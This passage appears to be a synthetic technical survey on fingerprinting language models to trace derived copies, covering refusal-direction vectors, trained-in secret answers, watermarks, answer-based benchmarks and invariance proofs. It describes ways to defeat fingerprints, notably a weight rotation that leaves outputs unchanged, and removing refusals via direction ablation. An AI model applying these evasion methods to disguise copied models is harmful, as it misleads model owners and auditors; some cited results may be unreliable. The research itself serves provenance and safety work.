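Two companies can build chat models from the same base, as Meta and DeepSeek did with Llama, so a fingerprint test may have to compare siblings like these.

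An examiner who suspects a model belongs to a certain family should therefore compare it with both the base and the chat version. Han and Takahashi compared Aegis-SFT-DPO only with the chat version, and it might have scored much higher against the base version, its probable parent.

### The proposed cut-off of 0.2

Aegis-SFT-DPO's cosine similarity of 0.18 is below Xu and Sheng's proposed cut-off of 0.2, so the test would wrongly treat the model as unrelated to Llama. The hh_harmful model would pass at 0.21, but probably not if the examiner compared hashes, because a hash score of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.31.

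Refusal directions may still distinguish related models from unrelated ones after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi also compared the refusal directions of two unrelated chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and found a cosine of about −0.05. Xu and Sheng's unrelated pairs had cosines of at most 0.031. A cut-off of 0.1 would separate all 20 related models from all of these unrelated pairs, but it needs testing on new models before anyone adopts it. It would work poorly with 128-bit hashes, whose scores vary by about 0.09 by chance.

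However, a cosine of 0.18 at one layer doesn't translate directly into a fingerprint score. Averaging over layers can raise the similarity if the drift differs from layer to layer. Suppose a parent has the same refusal direction at all n layers, and the derived model's direction has a cosine of c with it at each layer. If the drift at each layer is perpendicular to the drift at every other, averaging shrinks the drift but not the shared part, and the cosine between the two refusal vectors becomes

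c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n).

With c = 0.18 and n = 16, this is 0.59, well above the cut-off. If all layers drift in the same way, averaging leaves the score at 0.18. Real models probably fall between these extremes, since each layer builds on the output of the previous one. The score could also be lower than 0.18 if the other layers drifted further than the measured one.

The measured cosine depends on the choice of layer. One of the Qwen3.5 27B models had a cosine of 1.00 at layer 28 only because its maker had restricted the changes to layers 48 to 63. An average over most layers would include the changed ones. Han and Takahashi found that using another layer, or averaging over the last few tokens of a prompt, could shift the cosine by about 0.5 for several models.

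The studies also used different prompts. Xu and Sheng's vectors may partly capture the style and length of their prompts, which fine-tuning is less likely to change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so their vectors are less likely to capture these features. Han and Takahashi put the same instructions, including one to refuse unsafe requests, before every prompt.

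Even the sample of prompts can change the estimated refusal direction. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their own prompts, most refusal directions kept a cosine above 0.9 with the original estimate, but in the early and middle layers of their trained Qwen3 models the cosine was only 0.7 to 0.8.

Model selection probably also explains part of the difference. Xu and Sheng say they chose the most-liked models on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi started with 2,688 relatives of four small models, filtered them by how well their makers had documented them, and picked a varied set by hand. They deliberately included models with weakened safety, and repeated the procedure for the two larger families. Neither sample is random, so the share of low scores in either one is weak evidence about public models in general.

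Model size explains less, because small models had some of the lowest scores but so did an 8B model, and the lowest score for a fine-tuned model in Xu and Sheng's table belongs to a relative of Llama 3.1 70B. The two studies agree fairly well where they tested similar models. Each included an NVIDIA safety classifier built as an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, and the scores were 0.961 in Xu and Sheng's study and 0.94 in Han and Takahashi's.

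The 20 public models include no quantised models and no merges of different models, so they can't confirm Xu and Sheng's high scores for quantisation or their much lower scores for merging.

### What a change in direction says about safety

The other measurements also give little support for Xu and Sheng's idea that a lower cosine can reveal tampering. Han and Takahashi's sample included three models whose makers had removed refusals. Two had cosines of 0.57 and 0.77, but the third had a cosine of 1.00. Across all 20 models, the cosine was only weakly related to how much performance had declined on a combined test of safety and ability.

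Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found similar cosines between Mistral's refusal directions before and after fine-tuning, whether the model became more or less compliant with harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 52.1% to 69.6%, and the cosine was 0.737. Adding 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers to the training data lowered the share to 1.0%, and the cosine was 0.718.

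The direction can also persist after it has stopped controlling refusals. In the original Llama 3 8B chat model, removing the direction from the hidden states eliminated 69% of refusals of harmful requests. After training with the added examples, removing the model's new direction eliminated only 6%, although that direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.827 with the original direction. A fingerprint could still identify this model, because identification depends on the direction persisting, whether or not it causes refusals.

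### Refusal as more than one direction

The remaining refusals in that Llama model must depend on something other than the measured direction, perhaps a direction at another layer or several directions together. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) models refusal using k perpendicular directions, b₁ to b_k, found at a given layer. All combinations α₁b₁ + … + α_kb_k form a subspace, and those with no negative α form a "refusal cone".

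To measure how far the subspace moves during fine-tuning, they find the directions again in the altered model and calculate

drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀB_t‖\*.

The columns of B₀ and B_t are the old and new directions, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The drift is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. With k = 1, it is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine between the old and new directions.

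Suppose k = 2 and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts turns from b₁ to the orthogonal direction b₂. The cosine similarity of a single-direction fingerprint falls from 1 to 0, but the subspace containing both directions hasn't moved, so its drift is 0. A fingerprint based on the subspace would still match the model. It would also be unlikely to match another model by chance, because two random subspaces with k = 5 in 4,096 dimensions would have an average cosine of only about 0.03.

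But refusal subspaces can drift too. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples, the subspace moved steadily away from its original position as the model became more willing to answer harmful requests. They studied this drift in order to find ways to preserve refusals, and didn't test whether the subspace could still distinguish the altered model from unrelated ones.

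## Tests of fingerprints read from a model's answers

An examiner who suspects that a company is running a copied model usually can't see the model's weights and can only send prompts and read the answers. Fingerprints based on these answers are the closest counterpart to dynamic birthmarks. Like the API Birthmark, they use fixed inputs and record only what passes between the system and its surroundings. Xu and Sheng call the refusal vector a behavioural fingerprint, but they compute it from the model's hidden states.

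Answers are harder to compare than a program's library calls. Most models choose each token at random according to its predicted probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers, just as threads can change the order of a program's calls. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The company can also add a system prompt (hidden instructions) or retrieved documents to every request, which changes the answers but not the weights.

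### Secret questions and answers

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by teaching a model a secret answer before they release it. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method with four steps:

1. Write a prompt that combines random text with the instruction "FINGERPRINT", or put the random text into a short dialogue.
2. Choose a fixed answer.
3. Train the model to give this answer to the prompt. The training can change all the weights, only those that convert tokens into numbers, or those plus an adapter.
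4. Send the prompt to a suspect model and look for the answer.

In the version that *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses for comparison, eight random prompts share one random answer, and a single match is enough to identify the model. An independent model would almost never give that answer, so the method has high credibility. Its resilience depends on whether the model still gives the answer after further training.

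The original paper reports that the fingerprint persists after large-scale fine-tuning, but other researchers found a success rate of 0% on Llama 2 and Llama 3 after further fine-tuning (*CTCC*, 2025). They had inserted the fingerprint with a low-rank adapter, which they suggest may be partly responsible. *EverTracer* (2025) reports the same result in the same words, so it may not be independent evidence.

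Someone could also falsely claim ownership of a model by asking it many odd questions, writing down its answers and presenting them as a secret fingerprint. Chain & Hash prevents this by using a cryptographic hash function to assign an answer to each question. The function turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without computing it, so a claimant can't choose the answers to fit the model.

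If the hash picks each answer from a list of 256 words, the chance that an unmarked model gives all ten assigned answers is at most 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. If two matches were enough, the chance would be about 1 in 1,500, and a false claimant could find a set of questions that passes by trying a few thousand sets. A lenient threshold helps the fingerprint survive alterations but makes false claims easier. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) reports that the fingerprints survive fine-tuning, based on three separately marked versions of each model.

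Merging models can weaken a secret answer, because each parent contributes only part of its changes. *MergePrint* (2024) describes fingerprints designed to survive merging. The researchers put one fingerprint into WizardMath 7B and another into the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then merged both with Vicuna 7B. The merged model still gave both secret answers. Fingerprints also persisted in equal merges of six models. These merges combined models with a common base, so the results don't show whether fingerprints survive when the parents come from different families.

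Xu and Sheng report lower success rates for inserted fingerprints, with 52.1% (25 of 48 cases) for Instructional Fingerprinting and 58.3% (28 of 48) for Chain & Hash. These rates aren't directly comparable with the refusal vector's perfect score on the same test, because a method that picks one of six families would be right a sixth of the time by guessing, while a model is very unlikely to produce a secret answer by chance.

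It is also unclear how Xu and Sheng inserted the fingerprints. If they used public models, as in their other tests, those models can't have inherited a secret answer that their parent models never learned. For a fair test, Xu and Sheng would have had to add the fingerprints to the parent models first and then repeat every alteration themselves, but they don't mention doing this when they describe the comparison.

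### Marks spread across many answers

A developer can also insert a weak statistical pattern into all of a model's answers on one subject or in one language. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) examines a version that marks French text. At each step, a secret key and the preceding token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the remaining tokens are "red". The developer trains the model to prefer green tokens when it writes French.

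If a text of L tokens contains N green ones, the examiner computes

z = (N − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L),

where γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance, here 0.25. This is the number of standard deviations by which N exceeds the expected count. With 350 green tokens out of 1,000, z is 7.3, far too high for chance.

The mark badly damaged the model's French. On 500 creative-writing prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its wording is, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. The average score from a language model that graded the texts fell from 7.76 to 3.73. The original evaluation did not show this damage because it relied on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell only from 64% to 61%. The figures it reported as perplexity were also a different measure, average entropy.

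A birthmark can't harm a program in this way, because nobody inserts it. Some model fingerprints are inserted, so Xu and colleagues include harmlessness and stealth among their criteria. They also include robustness and reliability, which roughly correspond to resilience and credibility for birthmarks.

A weaker mark does less damage but takes more text to detect. If only 30% of the tokens are green, an examiner needs 4,000 tokens instead of 1,000 to reach the same z of 7.3. Hwang and colleagues tried weakening the preference for green tokens. At half strength, the mark still more than doubled perplexity, and at a quarter strength it was too weak to detect reliably after alterations. They got a better balance by favouring only green tokens that were already almost as likely as the model's top choice.

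Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, mark the structure of a model's conclusions instead of its choice of words. In mathematics, for example, a secret template specifies how the final sentence relates a calculation to its result. They train the model on answers that follow such templates, mixed with an equal number of ordinary answers. To test a suspect model, they ask 100 new questions on the subject and require more than 22 conclusions to match.

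That threshold is cautious. The researchers estimate that an unmarked model matches in at most 2.95% of its answers. If the answers are independent, its chance of even 10 matches is below 1 in 1,000.

The test succeeded in all 57 combinations of a marked model and a condition and raised no false alarms on the unmarked models. The conditions included quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning, but the researchers don't list merging among them. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 with 3 to 7 billion weights, so the results don't cover larger models.

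### Inherent patterns and the LeaFBench comparison

Many models are released without an inserted mark, so an examiner has to rely on how they normally answer. LLMmap sends a model eight carefully chosen prompts and uses a neural network to turn the answers into a vector, which it compares with the vectors of known models. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap distinguishes 42 model versions. However, recognising a known version is easier than recognising an altered descendant.

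Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested fingerprints on this harder task with a benchmark called LeaFBench. It contains 149 versions of seven foundation models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights, and covers 13 techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Some techniques alter the weights, while others change only how the model runs, such as its system prompt or temperature. The researchers compared each of 13 source models with all 149 versions, which gave 1,937 pairs.

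They tested four methods that use a suspect model's answers. Besides LLMmap, these were:

- Model Equality Testing (MET), a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.
- Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting (SEF), which converts each answer into a vector representing its meaning and averages the vectors.
- TRAP, which searches for a string of text that makes the source model reply with a chosen number, then checks whether the suspect gives the same number. The search requires the source model's weights, but not the suspect's.

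The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, the table includes HuRef and REEF, which need the suspect's weights.

| Method | All pairs | Fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter | Quantisation | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
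| MET | 0.654 | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| SEF | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.516 |
| TRAP | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
| REEF | 0.896 | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| HuRef | 0.994 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

After fine-tuning, three of the four answer-based methods did little better than guessing. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of unrelated pairs, the answer-based methods found 23% to 36% of the related pairs, while HuRef found 94%.

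The answer-based methods score much better on plain accuracy, from 82% to 89%, but a test that always answered "unrelated" could score about as well. If the seven families are of similar size, about six in seven pairs are unrelated, so that test would be right about 86% of the time.

The low scores for quantisation are surprising, since quantisation hardly changes a model's answers. The choice of source models probably explains much of this. LeaFBench compares an altered model with both the base and the chat version of its source, and a quantised chat model answers like the chat version. LLMmap's AUC ranged from 0.573 to 0.810 with chat versions as the source, and from 0.257 to 0.636 with base versions. TRAP showed the same pattern. As with refusal directions, an examiner should therefore compare the suspect with both versions.

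LeaFBench mostly tests ordinary changes. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that a host who knew how the fingerprints worked defeated most of ten schemes that had passed ordinary robustness tests.

### Getting more information out of the answers

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's answers reveal too little about its weights. A single unit of a network computes y = f(wx + k), where w is a weight and f is a curved function. The output y reflects w only through f, whereas the derivative dy/dx = w · f′(wx + k) also contains w as a direct factor. They prove, under a simplifying approximation, that the derivative carries more than four times as much information about w as the output.

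ZeroPrint measures how a model's answers change when the prompt changes slightly. It takes two code-completion prompts and makes four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones. It sends each of the ten prompts to the model 20 times, converts the prompts and answers into vectors, and estimates a matrix that relates changes in the prompt to changes in the answer.

On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.720, compared with 0.712 for TRAP. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, which was 0.013 for ZeroPrint and 0.027 for TRAP. The proof assumes that the derivative is known exactly, but ZeroPrint estimates it as a matrix with 589,824 entries from four variants per prompt. With 14 variants, the AUC rose to 0.778, which suggests that poor estimates partly explain the low score.

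Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, use the source model's weights to get more from the same text. Their method has four steps:

1. Send prompts to the suspect model and collect its answers.
2. Compute how probable each token of these answers is according to the source model and three unrelated reference models.
3. Use a neural network to turn the probabilities into a vector.
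4. Check whether this vector is closer to the source model's typical vector than to those of the reference models.

If the suspect often produces tokens that are likely under the source model but not under the reference models, it probably derives from the source. Its exact wording can vary from run to run without changing the result much.

The researchers tested six source models against versions that had been fine-tuned, merged or quantised, or that ran with other system prompts or retrieved documents. The method's AUC was between 0.946 and 1.000 for five source models and 0.822 for the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, on which TRAP scored higher (0.875). LLMmap scored between 0.507 and 0.924 on the six models. These scores pool all the changes, so they don't show how well the method works under each one.

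Much of the improvement may come from using the source model's probabilities. A basic version that measures only the probability the source model assigns to the answers had an AUC of 0.899 to 0.965 on the three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. It beat the full method on one of them. But with false alarms limited to 3%, the full method found 89% to 93% of the versions derived from these three models, compared with 63% to 72% for the basic version.

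### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

A model's wrong answers can also help identify it. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for questions about obscure numerical facts that a model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is false. Questions about common facts are less useful because most models answer them correctly, and questions about very obscure facts are less useful because a model's answers keep changing. On questions between these extremes, four models repeated their own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

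The researchers use these questions to check whether a reseller provides the model it advertises. They first ask the official model the same questions again to estimate how often its answers change, and take a cautious upper limit for this rate. They then count how many of the reseller's answers differ from the official model's earlier ones. If the limit is 15% and 30 of 100 answers differ, the official model would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing so many differences, so the reseller is probably using another model.

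Among 16 commercial services, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money or effort. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. Auditing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

This shows high credibility, but Fang and colleagues built the test to detect a different model, not to recognise a descendant. Fine-tuning could change enough answers for a derived model to fail the test. Repeated mistakes might still be good evidence of descent if they survive further training, but the study wasn't designed to measure that.

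### Students trained on a teacher's answers

Weight-based fingerprints can't connect a student trained from scratch with its teacher. Fingerprints in the answers might, because the student learns from those answers.

The distilled models in LeaFBench don't test this. HuRef, which compares weights, separated them perfectly from unrelated models, so they must have started from the source models' weights, like DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama. The answer-based methods' low scores therefore show that a model becomes hard to recognise after it has learned to answer like another.

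Wang and colleagues found that a distilled model can behave more like others distilled from the same teacher than like its own base model. They gave models a task and several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and recorded how often each model chose each tool. DeepSeek's distilled models made similar choices whether they were built on Llama or Qwen. The average distance between these models was 5.43, compared with 15.32 between them and models from other families.

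The Hermes 3 models showed the opposite pattern. Their developer had fine-tuned three base models with the same method, but each remained closer to its own base than to the other two. Tool choices can therefore reflect either a model's base or its later training, and an examiner can't know in advance which will matter more. The comparison of local models included no model with more than 14 billion weights, so it doesn't show how close DeepSeek's students are to their teacher, R1.

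Inserted marks can pass to students too. Nasery and colleagues' paper on inserting many fingerprints into one model cites two earlier studies in which a watermark passed from teacher to student. Sun and colleagues found that a student exceeded their threshold even when only 5% of its training examples came from the marked subject. The answer to a single secret question would probably not pass to a student, because the student would learn it only if someone happened to ask the teacher that question while collecting training data.

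Researchers disagree on whether a student should count as derived. Shao, Li and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of the source's learned weights, which excludes a student trained from scratch. Sun and colleagues hold that an owner should still be able to recognise a model after changes such as distillation. The disagreement matters because companies have accused competitors of distilling their models.

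A fingerprint match between a teacher and a student trained from scratch reflects a real link between the models, but it doesn't show that anyone copied the weights. It makes sense to keep the narrower definition and describe such students as trained on another model's answers.

Answers alone may not be enough to tell whether a model is a fine-tuned copy or a student, since Sun and colleagues' mark appears in both. The mark also does not show that a student's developer copied on purpose, because text written by popular models circulates on the web and can end up in training data by accident.

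## Mathematical arguments about what a transformation must preserve

A mathematical argument can cover every alteration of a given kind, including those nobody has tested. The main idea is invariance, which means that a trait f satisfies f(t(p)) = f(p) for every program or model p and every change t in a given class. An invariant trait survives all of those changes. If a trait isn't invariant, at least one of them alters it for at least one p, so its survival depends on which changes a copier makes.

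An invariant trait is useful only if it also distinguishes the program from others. For example, a program will contain instructions however a copier alters it, but so does every other program.

### Why no birthmark can survive everything

Suppose two people independently write programs p and q that behave identically on every input. Replacing p with q is then a semantics-preserving transformation, so a birthmark f that is invariant under all such transformations must give f(p) = f(q). But a credible birthmark must give f(p) ≠ f(q), because the programs were written independently. So no birthmark can be both perfectly credible and resilient to every semantics-preserving transformation.

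Myles and Collberg compared a recursive and an iterative factorial program, which compute the same function. A birthmark that survived every possible rewrite would have to be the same for both, so comparing birthmarks would classify the programs as copies.

A copier has little reason to alter a program if doing so takes as much work as writing a new one, so a birthmark only needs to survive changes that take less work. Obfuscators mostly rewrite a program's own code and leave its library calls alone. A trait that depends only on those calls stays the same under any such change, including renaming, inlining and loop unrolling. This explains why the API Birthmark still gave a similarity of 1.0 after obfuscation. These changes can alter the program's internal control flow, and the path birthmark's similarity for the same image reader fell to 0.08.

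The guarantee covers only transformations in the class. Adding a library call without side effects also preserves the program's behaviour, but it changes the calls the program makes, so the argument does not apply.

Traits at an interface can also lack credibility, as the system calls of checksum programs do. The calls that a copier can't remove are often ones that an independent programmer would also need.

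### Outputs as a trait of models

The same argument applies to models, but it is less limiting for them. A trait that is invariant under every output-preserving transformation can depend only on the model's outputs. Such a trait could still distinguish two independently trained models, because they practically never give the same probabilities for every possible text.

Fine-tuning makes this difficult because it changes the outputs. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, measured how much the next-token probabilities of several models differed from those of Llama 2 7B. The difference was zero for a disguised copy with the same outputs. But CodeLlama 7B, which derives from Llama 2 7B, differed from it more than two independently trained models did.

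A good model fingerprint therefore has to stay exactly the same under output-preserving transformations and nearly the same when further training changes the outputs.

### How far an error turns the refusal direction

Let r be the parent's refusal direction at one layer, with length 1, and suppose that fine-tuning adds an error of length e perpendicular to r. The new vector has length √(1 + e²) by Pythagoras, and its component along r is still 1. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is therefore 1/√(1 + e²).

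| Error e | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.20 |

The cosine falls slowly at first as the error grows, and reaches 0.71 only when the error is as large as the original difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The scores of 0.681 to 0.934 that Xu and Sheng report for fine-tuned models correspond to errors of 1.08 to 0.38 times that difference.

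Assuming a perpendicular error is reasonable if the error is random, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one. But the changes made by training aren't random, and training can also shrink the difference between the two kinds of prompt. If a share s of the original difference remains, the cosine becomes s/√(s² + e²). With e = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the cosine is 0.32, compared with 0.96 when s = 1.

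This may explain Han and Takahashi's score of 0.18 for a Llama adapter whose difference was about a tenth as large as the chat version's. With s = 0.1, an error of 0.55 reduces the cosine to 0.18, whereas without shrinking it would take an error of 5.5.

### Quantisation as noise and merging as averaging

Quantisation replaces a weight matrix W with W + E, where E contains the rounding errors. If the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts differ by v before multiplication by the quantised matrix, they differ by Wv + Ev afterwards. If the weights and rounding errors both behave like independent random numbers, the relative error e = ‖Ev‖/‖Wv‖ is roughly the standard deviation of the rounding errors divided by that of the weights.

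Four bits allow 16 values. If these are evenly spaced and cover three standard deviations of the weights on either side of zero, the step between them is 6/15 = 0.4 standard deviations. Rounding to the nearest value then causes an error with a standard deviation of 0.4/√12 ≈ 0.12. With e = 0.12, the cosine is 0.993.

Xu and Sheng's quantised models scored 0.966 to 0.993, which corresponds to errors of 0.27 to 0.12. The agreement is good for a rough calculation that covers only one matrix, since a real model has many layers that each add errors.

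The approximation gets worse with fewer bits. Two bits allow only four values, and the same calculation gives an error of 0.58 and a cosine of 0.87. A few unusually large weights can also widen the range, which makes every rounding step larger. Using more prompts removes only the part of the error that varies between prompts. The rest remains because the same rounded weights process every prompt.

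Suppose two models are fine-tuned from a common ancestor with weights θ, giving them weights θ + a and θ + b. Merging them by averaging gives θ + (a + b)/2. If the weight changes are small enough that the hidden states change in proportion to them, the merged model's refusal vector lies about halfway between those of its parents. If the parents' vectors have equal length and a cosine of c, the merged vector has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. For c = 0.8, this is 0.95.

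Merging can make the common ancestor easier to recognise. If k models each have an error e relative to the ancestor, and these errors are perpendicular to one another, averaging the models reduces the error to e/√k. With e = 1, each model has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the ancestor, and a merge of three has 0.87.

Xu and Sheng's merged models scored only 0.669 to 0.785. An equal merge of two siblings would score 0.72 if each sibling had a cosine of about 0.59 with the ancestor. Some of these merges therefore probably combined models from different families, used heavily altered parents, or did more than average the weights.

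The averaging argument fails for models without a common ancestor. Their hidden states use different coordinates, so adding their weights position by position combines unrelated numbers. The argument also fails after long training, when hidden states no longer respond in proportion to changes in the weights, and for merges that stack layers from different models.

### A rotation that changes the vector but not the answers

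The refusal vector depends on a model's internal coordinates, which are arbitrary. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (x, y), and the next layer computes 2x + y. Rotating the hidden state by 90 degrees gives (−y, x). If the layer's weights are rotated the same way, the layer computes twice the second number minus the first, which is still 2x + y. The output is the same, but a refusal direction of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the original.

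In general, a rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For any weight matrix W and hidden state x,

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits this observation to Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) and shows that the rotation cancels before a layer's nonlinear step and returns in the layer's output. *ARO* (2026) adds that every part of the model that reads or writes the hidden state must use the same rotation, from the first layer to the last.

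Zhu and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that rotating a model with the Llama architecture leaves its outputs unchanged for every input. In a numerical check, *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) found agreement to about 14 decimal places. Ordinary inference uses less precise arithmetic, but *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) reports that reordering a model's weights affects its performance less than nearly lossless quantisation does.

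The symmetry depends on how a model rescales its hidden states. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, an alternative, first subtracts the average of the numbers in the hidden state. This removes the hidden state's component along one particular direction, so most rotations would change the outputs. Reordering the numbers is a special kind of rotation that preserves the outputs with either method.

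A rotation Q turns each layer's refusal direction r into Qr, so it also rotates their average by Q. If f̂ is the original refusal vector, its cosine similarity with the rotated copy's vector is f̂ᵀQf̂. For a random rotation, Qf̂ is equally likely to point in any direction, so the expected cosine is 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Xu and Sheng's proposed cut-off of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations above that, so their test would practically always classify the copy as unrelated. Hashing the vector wouldn't help, because the hash score depends on the same angle.

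This result is derived algebraically. Xu and Sheng didn't rotate any models, and Zhu and colleagues rotated models but didn't compute refusal vectors, so neither group tested it directly. The algebra is exact apart from rounding, so a direct test would probably confirm it. Unlike the fine-tuning attack that Xu and Sheng mention, a rotation needs no training and doesn't change how the model refuses.

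### Why unrelated models score near zero

Independent training has much the same effect as a random rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of the small model Pythia 70M, each trained from different random weights. For each pair, McCann fitted the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto the other's.

‖R − I‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of R − I, measures how far the fitted rotation R turns a typical direction. Averaged over all directions, the cosine between a direction and its rotated version is 1 − ‖R − I‖²/(2n). McCann reports an average ‖R − I‖ of 31.99 for hidden states with n = 512 numbers, which gives a cosine of 0.0006. Knowing a typical direction in one model therefore doesn't help an examiner find its counterpart in another.

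The coordinates are much more stable within a single training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run, ‖R − I‖ was 16.81, which gives an average cosine of 0.72. Fine-tuned models usually start from a finished model and train for far less time, so it makes sense that they keep most of their parent's coordinates.

These results support the idea that a contrast unrelated to safety could also separate model families. McCann computed difference vectors between positive and negative sentences and between large and small numbers. Adding these vectors to the hidden states of independently trained versions of the model disturbed their outputs more than the original model's. This suggests that the vectors don't transfer to those versions, although McCann didn't report their cosines.

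A neutral contrast, such as the one between large and small numbers, might make a better fingerprint than the refusal vector. Chat training and the removal of refusals both target how a model responds to harmful requests, but they are less likely to change how it represents the size of numbers. This would be easy to test by comparing several such contrasts on the same fine-tuned models.

McCann goes further and argues that independently trained models compute the same function up to a rotation, but the evidence for this is weaker. A tool trained on one model could reconstruct another's hidden states well after rotation, but in a smaller model such a tool did almost as well on random noise with the same overall statistics. After rotation, the activity of individual features correlated across models at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average. The largest model tested had 70 million weights.

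### Undoing or ignoring the rotation

Zhu and colleagues tried fitting a rotation to align a suspect model with the original before comparing the two, but they consider this unreliable because the procedure also aligned independent models. In McCann's results, fitting a rotation also makes independent models look much more alike.

*REEF* instead uses centered kernel alignment, a measure that no rotation can change. Let X be a table with one row for each prompt's hidden state. The score depends on XXᵀ, which lists how similar each pair of hidden states is. After a rotation Q, this becomes (XQᵀ)(XQᵀ)ᵀ = XQᵀQXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the score stays the same.

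Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, tested REEF on reordered and rescaled copies of Llama 2 7B. Both scored 1.0000, while two unrelated models scored 0.25 and 0.27. But when Mistral 7B was the original, its descendants scored 0.85 to 0.89 and the unrelated Yi 1.5 6B scored 0.83, so a threshold separating them would have to fall within a gap of only 0.02.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports worse cases with the same measure. Two unrelated models, ChatGLM2 6B and Llama 3 8B, scored 0.91, while Vicuna 7B and a version of it with half its weights removed scored 0.001, so no threshold can classify both pairs correctly. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) also reports that REEF wrongly flags many independent models.

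The refusal vector is credible as a fingerprint because it depends on the model's coordinates, but this dependence also makes it vulnerable to rotation. Removing the coordinates makes a fingerprint more resilient but discards a difference between independent models. REEF compares how similar various prompts are to one another in each model's internal representations, and these similarities may be largely the same across capable models because they learn from similar text.

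### Products and spectra of weights

Weight-based fingerprints can avoid this problem, because they contain information that doesn't come from the prompts. HuRef multiplies weight matrices together so that a rotation cancels. One of its products is

E W_Qᵀ W_K Eᵀ,

where E contains the vectors that represent the tokens, and W_Q and W_K help determine which earlier tokens the model uses at each step. Rotating the model puts Q and Qᵀ next to each other inside the product, where they cancel.

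Zhu and colleagues computed three such products for Llama 2 7B and other models. Two fine-tuned descendants scored 0.99 to 1.00, and three independent models scored −0.01 to 0.13. But rotated copies of Llama 2 7B and the two descendants scored only 0.03 to 0.16, so HuRef couldn't distinguish them from independent models.

The cancellation fails because the model also multiplies the numbers in its hidden states by learned scale factors, which HuRef's products leave out. Zhu and colleagues changed these factors along with the rotation. According to the formulas in their proof, an examiner could restore the cancellation by including the factors in the neighbouring weight matrices before computing the products, but they didn't test this correction.

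HuRef scored almost perfectly in LeaFBench but failed here, which shows that a high score on ordinary changes doesn't imply invariance. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite weakness, where someone making a false claim can choose the input tokens so that two unrelated models look similar under HuRef.

GhostSpec (Wang and colleagues) and SELF (Zhang and colleagues) are methods that need no inputs. Both use singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions. If a matrix stretches one direction threefold and leaves another unchanged, its singular values are 3 and 1. A rotation changes those directions but not the amount of stretching.

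Zhang and colleagues prove that the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ, in their notation, do not change under reordering or certain paired changes to the two matrices. The proof uses only the fact that a reordering is a kind of rotation, so it holds for any rotation. As with HuRef, an examiner would first have to include the scale factors.

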